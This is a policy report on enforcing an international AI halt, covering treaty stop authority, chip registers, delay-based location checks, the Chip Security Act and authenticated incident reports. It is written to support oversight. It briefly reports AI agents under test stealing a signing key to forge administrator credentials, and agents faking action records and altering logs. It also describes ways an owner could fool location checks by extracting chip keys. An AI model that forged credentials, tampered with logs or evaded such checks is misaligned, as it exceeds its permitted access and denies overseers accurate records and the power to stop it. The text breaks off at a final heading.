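# Stopping AI compute under an international halt: remote shutdown, local stop authority and response delay

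## What an international halt would have to stop

An international halt is an agreement between states to stop a specified kind of AI development, usually the training of models above some amount of computing. No such agreement is in force. The researchers who have drafted one worry mainly that AI systems far more capable than people could escape human control. Their proposals rely on the fact that training such systems takes thousands of specialized chips, which sit in buildings and draw electricity. Enforcing a halt therefore ultimately means stopping chips at particular sites. To stop a particular group of chips, somebody has to know which building they are in. The order has to reach a person or device that can act on it, and the recipient needs grounds to believe it is genuine. Someone or something then has to cut off the computation at the program, the chip, the cable or the power supply,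 and keeping the chips off afterwards is a separate task.

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Developers connect these chips into clusters that can work on a single job. Clusters do both training, which adjusts a model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behavior), and inference, which runs the finished model, for example to answer a user. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. People in this debate usually measure a cluster's speed in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, which is 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers.

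A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but then run on only a few (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*). If a halt begins before anyone has trained a dangerous model, enforcers can therefore concentrate on large clusters. If it begins later, they have to watch every small cluster that could run a copy.

### The draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that argues for stopping the race to superintelligence, has published one detailed draft agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains full treaty text with commentary. A shorter version with the same thresholds appeared in the IASEAI conference proceedings in July 2026, and in it Scher and colleagues still wrote that the political will for such an agreement does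 not exist.

The coalition starts with the United States and China, and other states join later. The two founders form an Executive Council that sets policy by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General keeps the registers of chips, reviews training runs and coordinates inspections, and either council member can veto the body's decisions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier text from If Anyone Builds It, had a council of 15 states that decided most matters by majority, so the later draft gives the United States and China much more power to block decisions.

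The draft's central limits apply to training. It bans any run above 10^24 FLOP. It also bans further training above 10^23 FLOP on models that existed before the agreement, because many of them are already public and cannot be recalled. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must report it beforehand, open the code and data to review, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Anyone may train below 10^22 FLOP without asking permission.

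These limits are low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and would have broken the ban. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the same threshold by mid-2025. They set it low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and because better algorithms keep reducing the FLOP that a given capability requires. They assume a threefold reduction each year, while Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. Even at threefold, a capability that requires 10^24 FLOP today would require about 1.2 × 10^22 in four years, almost down to the level where monitoring ends. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses.

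Inspectors can check a FLOP limit only where they can monitor the chips, so the draft also sets a hardware threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025. Any set of AI chips with more computing capacity than that, or with more than 1,280 GB of memory (the total for 16 H100s), is a "covered chip cluster". Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if their owner has networked them to work together. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building are therefore covered, because they contain 24 chips.

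The limit of 16 H100s is based partly on how long a cluster of that size would take to complete a forbidden training run. An H100 works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and a well-run training job gets about half of a chip's top speed. These two factors cancel, leaving about 989 trillion operations per second for each chip and 1.58 × 10^16 for sixteen. At that rate, the cluster needs 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. An owner just under the limit could therefore train unobserved for a week, but a forbidden run would take impractically long. At the same optimistic rate per chip, 100,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in under three hours, well within the 24 hours the draft gives a state to admit inspectors to a suspected site.

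States get 120 days to find their covered clusters, move them into declared facilities and hand over a register with the location, type and quantity of the chips and, where available, their serial numbers. They update it at least every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead. (Whether other states could trust such a register depends on how well anyone can track chips.)

The agreement would still let existing models serve users from monitored facilities and let private owners keep their data centers. The Technical Body can exempt work such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety evaluations, even above 10^24 FLOP. Chip factories can keep producing under supervision. Scher and colleagues defend these allowances because they value the permitted uses and believe monitoring can work, but they concede that a state that breaks out of the agreement would already have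 the chips. If states had scrapped their chips and factories, it might need a decade or more to rebuild.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause during which computing capacity keeps expanding. In one comparison, a follower six months behind the leader needs 12.0 months to catch up in secret, but only 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader. Deterring it then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The MIRI draft partly addresses this growth in capacity by letting its council cap annual chip production, but only by consensus.

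### The right to stop and the means to stop

Several clauses of the draft provide for stopping work on a running cluster. The Technical Body can order developers to pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, when monitoring finds worrying capabilities or behavior. A state that discovers a run above the limits must halt it and may resume it only with the Technical Body's approval. If the Technical Body concludes that available methods cannot determine what a set of chips is doing, the operator must power them off. Inspectors or other approved checks then continually confirm that the chips stay off.

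All of this is stop authority, the recognized right to order or carry out a shutdown. Stop capability is the technical means to carry one out, and it is easy to have either without the other. For example, the Technical Body could issue a valid pause order without any means of shutting down the hardware, and a technician can power off a hall of servers without being authorized to. National shutdown laws have the same gap, because a statute can require a shutdown without providing the equipment for it.

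Each council member can veto the Technical Body, so on a plain reading the United States or China could block an order to pause a cluster on its own territory. The clause on pause orders also sets no deadline for compliance. If a state refuses to comply, the others can only impose sanctions and, as a last resort, take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on the hardware.

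AI compute can be stopped locally or remotely. In a local stop, people or equipment at the data center shut the machines down. This needs little new technology, but it depends on whoever controls the building, who may be the party breaking the agreement in a dispute between states. A remote stop comes from outside the site, either by a command or by withholding a permission that the chips need. It could work against an unwilling owner if the mechanism was built in beforehand and the owner cannot remove it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) finds that some existing proposals expect violations to lead to sanctions or referral to the UN Security Council, as under most treaties, while others imagine signatories who hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any one of them can halt development by withholding its key. The MIRI draft relies on inspectors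 at first and lists remote deactivation by the council as a possible method, but existing chips have few features that would support it.

### Where to cut

"Stopping the AI" can mean at least five different acts, and most of them leave something running.

| Point of interruption | The act | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| User access | The operator closes accounts or takes the service offline | The model stays loaded; training and the operator's own use continue |
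| Running job | The operator ends the program | The chips stay powered and ready; saved copies allow a restart |
| Chip | A command, a missing license or a technician disables particular chips | Other chips continue, and stored models stay intact |
| Server | Staff unplug a machine with all its chips | The rest of the cluster can take over the work |
| Power supply | Staff disconnect the building from the grid and from its backup power | No computation on site; copies of the model elsewhere |

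If a halt order does not specify what must be interrupted, operators can interpret it in the least disruptive way. An operator could close a chatbot to the public, for example, while a training run continues in the next hall. Policy texts often target the AI system rather than the hardware. According to the table of halting provisions in *The Law of Stop* (2026), the OECD's AI Principles and the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST both refer to stopping the AI system, but neither creates a binding authority to do it. Because a system is software and can move to other chips, a halt on computing has to specify hardware.

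The measures in the lower rows of the table are harder to evade but disrupt more unrelated services. Cutting main and backup power gives the clearest proof that chips are idle, and outsiders can check it from the building's power draw or perhaps its heat, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). It also shuts down any hospital record or payment system in the same building. Unplugging only the AI servers avoids that damage, but inspectors may need cameras or a visit to confirm it. To make checking easier, Scher and colleagues ask states to avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers, though they acknowledge that the two often share buildings today.

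None of the cuts in the table removes the model, so a power cut delays work only for as long as it lasts. A training program periodically saves its state in files called checkpoints, so an operator who stops a run loses only the work done since the last checkpoint. Ordinary training also leaves copies of the weights, the trained parameters, on many machines. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk drive. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem.

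### Signed messages

Orders, incident reports, location checks and chip licenses all travel as messages, and the recipient needs to know who sent each one and when. A digital signature helps establish who sent it. The sender uses a secret number, the private key, to compute a short code from the exact text of the message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, and changing a single letter makes the check fail. If a data center signs the message "cluster 7 is off", the signature shows that the holder of the data center's key produced those words. But an operator who has since restarted cluster 7 could send yesterday's message again, and its signature would still be valid. To prevent this, the inspector first sends a nonce, a number used only once, such as 8317 (real ones are far longer), and requires a signature on "cluster 7 is off, 8317". Yesterday's message doesn't contain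 that number, so the inspector would reject it. Signatures and nonces don't show that a statement is true, because an operator can sign a false statement that includes the new number, and a thief with the private key can sign anything.

### How ready the measures are

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades 35 measures by their technological readiness as of July 2025. "High" means no technological hurdles, "medium" means significant effort before real-world use, and "low" means no working prototype exists. Measures that people carry out at a known site score well. Inspecting data centers, monitoring them continuously and restricting what runs in them all rate high, as does tracking chip shipments through manufacturers. Moving chips into declared data centers rates medium. The low grades go mostly to measures that the technology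 itself would have to enforce, such as location tracking built into the chip, usage limits in hardware and monitoring by software. Control over consumer computers also rates low.

The high grade for restrictions at the data center needs careful reading, because it covers both chip kill-switches and simpler measures such as limits on the links between chips. The grade is probably right for a switch that willing staff operate, but a switch that has to work against the owner looks more like the hardware mechanisms in the low group. The three authors call their grades preliminary. The grades also measure only technology, so a "high" for inspections does not mean that any state would admit the inspectors.

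Barnett's August 2026 paper assigns no new grades, but its account of the hardware is hardly more encouraging. Chip monitoring still has to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations and withstand attacks by states. Barnett writes that if nobody trusts the monitoring, states might, as a last resort, power off or disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. That requires no new invention, but it would stop all the permitted inference that was supposed to make a halt bearable. The treaty draft, the grades and this later assessment all come from MIRI, so they are not independent checks on one another.

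Barnett and colleagues treat emergencies separately, in an appendix without grades. They describe shutting down a dangerous AI that runs only in data centers as "relatively technically straightforward". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that such confidence assumes people will recognize the danger in time, trace it to machines they can reach, and interrupt it without causing something worse. These assumptions are reasonable for a registered cluster with staff on duty, but much weaker for an AI that has copied itself across personal computers or a network of hijacked machines. Barnett and colleagues think that finding all the copies could be effectively impossible. They offer drastic measures for further study: shutting down parts of the electrical grid, electromagnetic pulse weapons, and pervasive cyberweapons.

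A halt is easier for now because even a model whose weights anyone can download needs costly clusters to run for many users at once. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) identifies those clusters as the concrete point of intervention, but warns that training or inference spread over a true peer-to-peer network might have no such point. It reports that developers in that field recognize the lack of an off-switch and have no clear solution. For an autonomous AI already loose on many machines, Barnett refers to a RAND report that considers high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and a shutdown of the global internet. He adds that even these might fail, since some data centers are shielded against such pulses.

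## Verifying where the chips are

Most ways of stopping a cluster require knowing where it is. Inspectors have to know which building to enter, and a utility has to know which line feeds it. Under the MIRI draft, each state reports these locations itself in a register of its covered clusters. A register costs little and identifies the building directly, but it is only as complete as the state chooses to make it. Inspectors who count 8,000 chips in a declared hall have confirmed that entry, but they can't tell from the count whether the state has another 2,000 chips in an undeclared warehouse.

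Shipment records can show that chips are missing. If a manufacturer delivered 50,000 chips to a country and the country's register lists 46,000, then 4,000 are unaccounted for, although the records don't show where they went. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips through the supply chain over searching for secret data centers. Few companies make the chips, so there are few places to watch. A covert data center may be hard to spot, and developers can also split one training run across several sites, in which case no single building looks large enough to matter.

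Resale and smuggling weaken these records, because a manufacturer's list would still show a chip's first buyer after the chip had changed hands. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes vendors at a Shenzhen market openly selling H100s that US rules bar from China. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

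Physical inspection is the most reliable way to verify the chips at a known site, and it could begin at once. Inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They mainly need permission to enter, which a state may refuse in order to protect military or commercial secrets. Remote location verification avoids that problem because the chip responds to a signal sent from outside and may reveal only its general area. This method needs either new chips or an extra processor beside each old one, and both have to resist tampering by the owner.

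### How hard a hidden cluster is to find

Scher and colleagues would have intelligence agencies and police search jointly for undeclared chips, using shipment data, mandatory reports, power monitoring, public information, whistleblowers and inspections of suspected sites. Their success would depend heavily on the size of the cluster, as a rough calculation of power demand shows. The calculation assumes that an H100 draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, and that an average American home draws 1.2 kilowatts. The training times assume the same optimistic speed per chip as the treaty calculation above.

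| H100s in the cluster | Power draw | Homes with the same demand | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 120,000 | 2.8 hours |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 12,000 | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 1,200 | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.14 MW | 120 | 4 months |

A site with 100,000 chips needs a power connection as large as a small city's, and its owner could hardly hide the construction from the grid company or from satellites. A site with 10,000 chips still uses a lot of electricity, but so do many factories and ordinary data centers, and someone would probably have to look inside to tell them apart. A thousand chips fit into part of a commercial data center. A hundred fit into thirteen servers, where power monitoring is nearly useless, so finding them would depend on purchase records and informants.

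The clusters that could exceed the training limit within hours are the easiest to find. A cluster of about 1,000 chips is harder to find because it could look ordinary from the street, yet it could exceed the limit in under two weeks. Several such clusters working together would need less time.

The evidence for detecting AI compute by its power use and heat is limited. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates power monitoring as deployable today for coarse detection and adds that infrared imaging can detect heat from undeclared data centers. But power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modeling, and Ansari found no published study of how often such methods raise false alarms. Older training runs were also small enough to escape notice. The language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, an average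 of 150 kilowatts, near the bottom row of the table.

### Measuring distance by delay

The leading method of remote verification uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted computer at a known place, often called a landmark server, sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock. The chip signs the nonce with its private key and sends the result back. When the reply arrives, the server stops the clock and checks the signature.

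Light in optical fiber covers about 200,000 kilometers per second, or 200 kilometers per millisecond. Suppose the reply arrives after 1 millisecond. In that time a signal could have traveled 200 kilometers in total, out and back, so the chip is at most 100 kilometers away. In general,

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

The real distance is usually shorter, because cables bend and because routers and the chip add delay. A signal takes 0.2 milliseconds to make the round trip between the server and a chip 20 kilometers away. If equipment along the way adds 0.8 milliseconds, the server measures 1 millisecond, which puts the chip within 100 kilometers. If the owner deliberately adds another 9 milliseconds, the limit grows to 1,000 kilometers, which is still correct but much less useful.

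An owner can't make a chip seem closer than it is. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen needs at least 26 milliseconds to answer a Singapore server over fiber, and no change to the cables can cut that to 1 millisecond. Radio links are faster than fiber because signals in air travel at nearly 300,000 kilometers per second. A cautious inspector would use that speed in the formula, and the 1-millisecond reply would then place the chip within 150 kilometers instead of 100.

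The nonce has to be unpredictable as well as new. If the owner could guess it, the distant chip could sign it in advance, and a cheap computer beside the landmark server could send the answer on time. The server's position matters too, because secretly moving it would also move the circle.

The method depends on the private key staying inside the chip. An owner who extracts the key can copy it into a small computer near the server. That computer will then pass every check while the real chip trains models on another continent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls protecting the key the main security issue. Protecting it is hard because the owner may be a state with a good laboratory and may hold the chip for years.

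Delay checks suit export control better than they suit a halt. An exporter mostly wants to know that a chip sold to Singapore hasn't gone to China. The Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 kilometers away, so even a slow reply of 10 milliseconds to a server in Singapore is good enough, because a radio signal can cover at most 1,500 kilometers each way in that time. For a halt, enforcers need to find the building that holds the chip. A reply that places the chip within 100 kilometers of a server still leaves about 31,400 square kilometers to search, slightly more than the area of Belgium. Replies to several servers narrow that area, but enforcers still need a register, an inspector or an informant to locate the building.

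### What works today

Researchers had worked out the idea by 2024, when *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* described it, citing Brass and Aarne, among others. Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman and former particle physicist, then took it to policymakers. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (2025), he proposed trusted modules that would send the chips cryptographic challenges to verify their location.

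Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, that delay-based verification has since been demonstrated on Nvidia H100s. The demonstrations suggest that existing chips can answer such challenges without new circuits. They are weaker evidence that the check would work against an owner trying to defeat it, because signing a number on a cooperative machine is easier than withstanding tampering.

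Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the method, also acknowledges that checks in software or firmware (the low-level code that runs a device) are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, which would need considerably more research. It proposes running the checks inside the "confidential computing" mode of current chips, which shields code and data from whoever operates the machine. It argues that this would deter smugglers cheaply, and that hiding a large data center would require faking the location of many thousands of chips. This is reasonable for smugglers, but a government that had found one reliable way to extract keys could probably repeat it, and the large number of chips would then protect much less.

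Nvidia announced its own location software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as a tool for customers to monitor their chips. The software communicates with Nvidia's servers and can show which country a chip is in, starting with the Blackwell generation, according to APH Networks' *Nvidia Develops Location Tech for Blackwell Chips*, which relays a Reuters report. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require some specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the tool for Commerce Department audits, and promised to check customers' sites after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* puts the tool's reach at more than 100,000 data center chips, roughly enough for one very large training run. Knowing which country a chip is in helps export officials but is of little use to an inspector verifying a halt,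 and China would have no particular reason to believe information from an American company.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make some form of location check a condition for exporting advanced AI chips. Huizenga (2026), a Michigan Republican, offered a full text of the bill on June 28 as an amendment to the House's annual defense bill, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. The amendment would require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go to a foreign country or move within one. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether a chip has been illegally diverted to a country under a US arms embargo or to another destination named by the Secretary of Commerce.

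Under the text, the mechanism can be a tracker, periodic on-site audits or inventories, regular statements from a reliable company that it still controls all its chips, or delay checks through a landmark server. The Secretary may approve other methods and set different rules for different regions and companies.

The deadlines run from the day the bill becomes law. The Secretary would have 210 days to report to Congress on suitable mechanisms, 270 days to propose regulations and one year to issue the final rule and impose the requirement. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, exporters would have to comply by the end of 2027. Annual studies of stronger mechanisms would begin two years after enactment.

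Earlier versions were stricter about both technology and reporting. A July 2025 marked-up draft from the House Rules Committee still specified location verification, although it had already extended the deadline for a reporting rule from 180 days to one year. That rule would have required license holders to tell the government promptly if they had credible information that a chip was away from its authorized location. In the June 2026 text, the final rule "may include" a duty to report failed checks, and companies first get reasonable time to repair the mechanism.

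The Act does not require any shutdown function. Under its rules of construction, nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, presents this rule as an explicit ban on kill switches. But the rule does not forbid anyone to build one, and another clause preserves the Secretary's other export-control powers.

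One of the Act's less-discussed provisions may be the most useful for a halt. It lets the Secretary keep a record of exported chips, with the location and current user of each, and demand the information needed to maintain it. That would be the start of a register, but it would leave out two large groups of chips. The Act does not apply to chips in the United States, which would be a founding member of the coalition in the MIRI draft. It also can't reach chips that Chinese companies make and sell at home, which Beijing would have to register itself. Huawei alone shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion column by a former congressman.

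The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0, with support from both parties, on March 26, 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). Its supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. The House passed its version of the defense bill 219 to 206 on July 22, while the Senate was still deadlocked over opening debate (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). By November, the Senate's version contained the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

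Unnamed people told Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed on December 3 to include all three bills in the final package, which removed the last known obstacle in the negotiations. They also said that House and Senate leaders had already approved and that the bills had changed little. The Act was likely to become law, but as of December 4 negotiators had not released the package and Congress had not passed it, so the final wording could differ from the June text.

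### What the industry objects to

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress in March 2026 that the requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives reacted differently in private technical discussions, saying "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not confirm his account. One side's recollection of a private conversation is weak evidence that the requirements are feasible. Nvidia's decision in November to require its own tool for some customers is stronger evidence, at least for identifying which country a chip is in when its owner cooperates.

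Opponents also argue that a tracking function would create a security vulnerability. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, made this argument against an earlier version of the bill that would have built location verification into the chips. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, warns that features that "call home" could expose sensitive sites to attack, and that owners could route location signals through proxy computers or switch them off.

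A proxy can defeat a location check that trusts a network address, but not one that measures delay, unless the proxy holds a stolen key. Without the key, a proxy near the server still has to wait for the distant chip to sign the number. Switching the check off does hide the chip's location, but the chip then stops responding, and officials have to find out whether it is broken, offline or has been moved, for example to Shenzhen.

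In response to the security objection, supporters say that the bill mandates no particular technology. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that operators of offline sites could choose audits, which need no outside connection. The June text also says that the Act does not direct the Secretary to require anything that would meaningfully weaken a chip's cybersecurity. These provisions answer much of the criticism of the 2025 version. But the software a company installs could still have flaws, and any code that communicates with an outside server gives attackers a possible target.

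Some also worry that location checks would grow into surveillance of what customers compute. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, ITI, a technology trade group, objected that the March 2026 version of the act raised the possibility of "workload verification methods", which it said could drive away foreign customers who already distrust American technology. The June text drops that phrase but still requires the Secretary to study ways to prevent "unauthorized use".

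The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Commerce Department would need ten more employees, at a total of $12 million through 2031, and that the bill's mandate on private companies would cost less than $214 million a year, the threshold above which federal law treats such a mandate as expensive. Export licenses are already compulsory for these chips, and the office does not count new license conditions as mandates, so the estimate for companies covers the cost of supplying information but not the cost of the security mechanisms. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September that delay checks were the cheapest of the permitted options, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which also relays MIT Technology Review.

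The former congressman in Townhall fears a larger cost in lost markets. He voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and he says foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. The precedent is worth taking seriously, though a location check is a much lighter burden than treating a product as a munition. The June text also lets the Secretary waive the requirements, with 30 days' notice to Congress, if they unduly burden American competitiveness. A waiver would protect exporters but leave gaps in any record of where the chips are.

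### What a location check leaves open

Even a perfect location check would give officials only part of the information they need to enforce a halt. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), treats a chip's location, its user and its use as separate things to verify. A chip in a declared hall could pass a delay check every hour while working on a training run far above 10^24 FLOP, because the check only requires the chip to sign a number, which neither reveals nor interrupts its other work. If officials learned through the Chip Security Act that a chip had reached a forbidden country, the Act would give them no way to disable it. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a license before they connect.

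## Reporting an incident so that others can act on it

The reason to stop a cluster will often come from somebody else's report, such as one from a company that has found intruders in its network or an inspector who has noticed an undeclared training run. The recipient then has to decide, on another party's word, whether to interrupt machines worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Authenticating the report means checking who sent it, that the text hasn't been altered and that it is recent, which can take minutes. Verifying the incident itself requires confirmation from evidence independent of the reporter and may take days.

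### A sample report

Suppose that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, are breaking into the computers of a Norwegian power company. Norway's cyber security center traces them to a data center near Montreal and asks Canada to stop the machines. In this invented case, the report might look like this:

| Field | Sample entry | What the recipient does with it |
|---|---|---|
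| Sender | Duty officer, Norwegian cyber security center | Looks up the center's public key and telephone number |
| Signature | A code computed from the whole text, including report number 417 | Checks that nobody has altered the report |
| Time | Sent 02:10; intrusion first seen 01:25 and still going on | Judges how urgent it is and which logs to pull |
| Affected site | Hall 4 of a registered data center, 10,000 H100s | Finds the machines and whoever runs them |
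| Evidence | Extracts from connection logs; "source probable, not confirmed" | Compares them with other records |
| Requested action | Pause all jobs in Hall 4 for two hours and preserve the logs | Decides whether the evidence justifies this much |
| Acknowledgment | Reply by 02:25, naming the person who will decide | Takes responsibility for the case |

If a report named only the company, Canada would have to choose between stopping everything the company runs and stopping nothing. The requested action is also short and reversible, so Canada can agree to it on weaker evidence than it would need to close the hall. At the price in the MIRI draft, roughly $500,000 for 16 H100s, the hardware in Hall 4 cost about $310 million. Spread over four years, that is about $9,000 an hour, so a two-hour pause wastes around $18,000 of machine time, though customers who lose a service may suffer much larger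 losses.

### From receipt to a decision

At 02:11 a server in Ottawa automatically confirms receipt, but this doesn't show that anyone has read the message. A duty officer opens the message at 02:20 and sends her name to Oslo.

The Canadian officer checks the signature against a public key that the two governments exchanged beforehand. Canada didn't ask for this report, so it couldn't supply a nonce in advance, and an attacker could be resending an old message. She sends a nonce now, and Norway returns it signed together with the report number. She also phones the center on the number she has on file, since a forger could have put a false one in the message. By 02:30 she knows that the sender controls Norway's key and that somebody at the center has confirmed the report.

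Next she looks for evidence that Norway didn't supply. The data center keeps logs of its own traffic, but its operator may want to hide the incident, and agents that control the machines may have changed the logs. The telecom company that carries the traffic has separate records. At 03:10 it confirms that Hall 4 connected to the power company at the times in the Norwegian logs. Outsiders could have hijacked the machines, so this doesn't prove that the data center's owner launched the attack. That uncertainty hardly matters for a pause, because the machines are part of the attack either way, but it would matter a great deal for sanctions.

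The officer then takes the case to an official with stop authority, who orders the pause at 03:25, an hour and a quarter after Norway sent the report, including 40 minutes for corroboration. The escalation was quick only because Canada had decided in advance who could give the order and what evidence would be enough. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) recommends that AI companies settle both questions before an incident. In its fictional example, a company learns from journalists that people are misusing its model, and its security manager takes the matter to an emergency meeting. The company then restricts the model for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, and informs government agencies and industry partners. In an international halt, the agencies would need to hear much earlier, because the operator might be the one breaking the rules.

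### Correctly signed and still wrong

Norway's report could pass every signature check and still be mistaken. If a log server's clock was wrong, the report could name the wrong customer, and if the register was outdated, it could place the addresses in Hall 4 when they now belong to Hall 6. The report could also be a lie, since a government that wanted to slow a rival's training run could sign a false accusation with its own genuine key.

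A thief who stole a government's reporting key could send false reports that other governments would accept as genuine. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing obtained a signing key from one of the company's internal systems and used it to forge administrator credentials, which the system accepted, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Governments would presumably protect their reporting keys better than that, but they would also face more capable thieves. Telephoning a known person to confirm a report helps because a thief who has only the key can't answer the call. Governments also need a way to learn that a compromised key has been cancelled. If Norway cancelled its key and Canada didn't know, for example, Canada would keep accepting the thief's messages.

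Evidence from the suspect machines may be unreliable because the agents running on them could have tampered with it. Representative Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat, wrote to OpenAI that outside investigators had found agents faking records of their actions and trying to alter logs. Records that the agents can't reach, such as a carrier's traffic data or a utility's meter readings, are stronger evidence.

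Employees pose the opposite problem, because they may have true and important information but no official key. Their company won't sign a report that it wants to suppress, and they may fear losing their jobs if they sign in their own names. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI in October to protect whistleblowers and to keep its pause on models in place until independent oversight exists. A reporting office could let employees register a key privately, so that the office could recognize later messages from the same person without revealing that person's identity.

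### How much evidence to require

A stricter standard of evidence prevents needless stops but lets real incidents run longer. Suppose an office receives 1,000 reports a year, of which 10 describe real emergencies. One check, such as a comparison with a carrier's records, confirms 95 percent of the real reports and wrongly confirms 5 percent of the rest. If the office acts after one positive check, it will catch 9.5 of the 10 emergencies on average and order about 50 needless stops. If it requires a second, independent check of the same quality, it will catch about nine emergencies and order only two or three needless stops. But confirming each emergency will take 80 minutes instead of 40 if each check takes as long as the Canadian one. The second check also adds no evidence if it relies on the same falsified logs as the first.

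The right standard depends on what each kind of error costs. Let *p* be the probability that a report is true, *L* the damage that a real incident would do while officials keep checking, and *C* the cost of a needless stop. Stopping at once is better on average when *p* × *L* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or in other words when

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*).

If a needless pause would cost $1 million and waiting would allow $50 million of damage, officials should pause the cluster as soon as they think the report has a 2 percent chance of being true. For a permanent closure that would cost $500 million, they would need to be about 91 percent sure. In practice, nobody knows precisely how much damage waiting would allow. An office known to act at 2 percent would also attract false reports from anyone who wanted to disrupt a competitor, and those would make later reports less believable.

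*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes different responses to accidents and to AI systems that deliberately resist control. Accidents would trigger automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt a stock market after a sharp fall. If a system resisted control, officials would authorize increasingly severe measures and keep verifying the threat as they did so. Gruetzemacher calls verification crucial and very challenging but leaves it outside the framework, and argues that a response should still work when verification is poor. That argument is easier to accept for a circuit breaker that someone can reset in minutes than for the shutdown of a national network.

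A very low standard for stopping something doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop it. *The Law of Stop* describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026 and caught his shirt in the steps. Anyone there could have pressed the stop button without permission or proof, but riders walked past for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. The sample report calls for acknowledgment by a named person because a warning that reaches many people may leave none of them feeling responsible.

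### The Hugging Face intrusion

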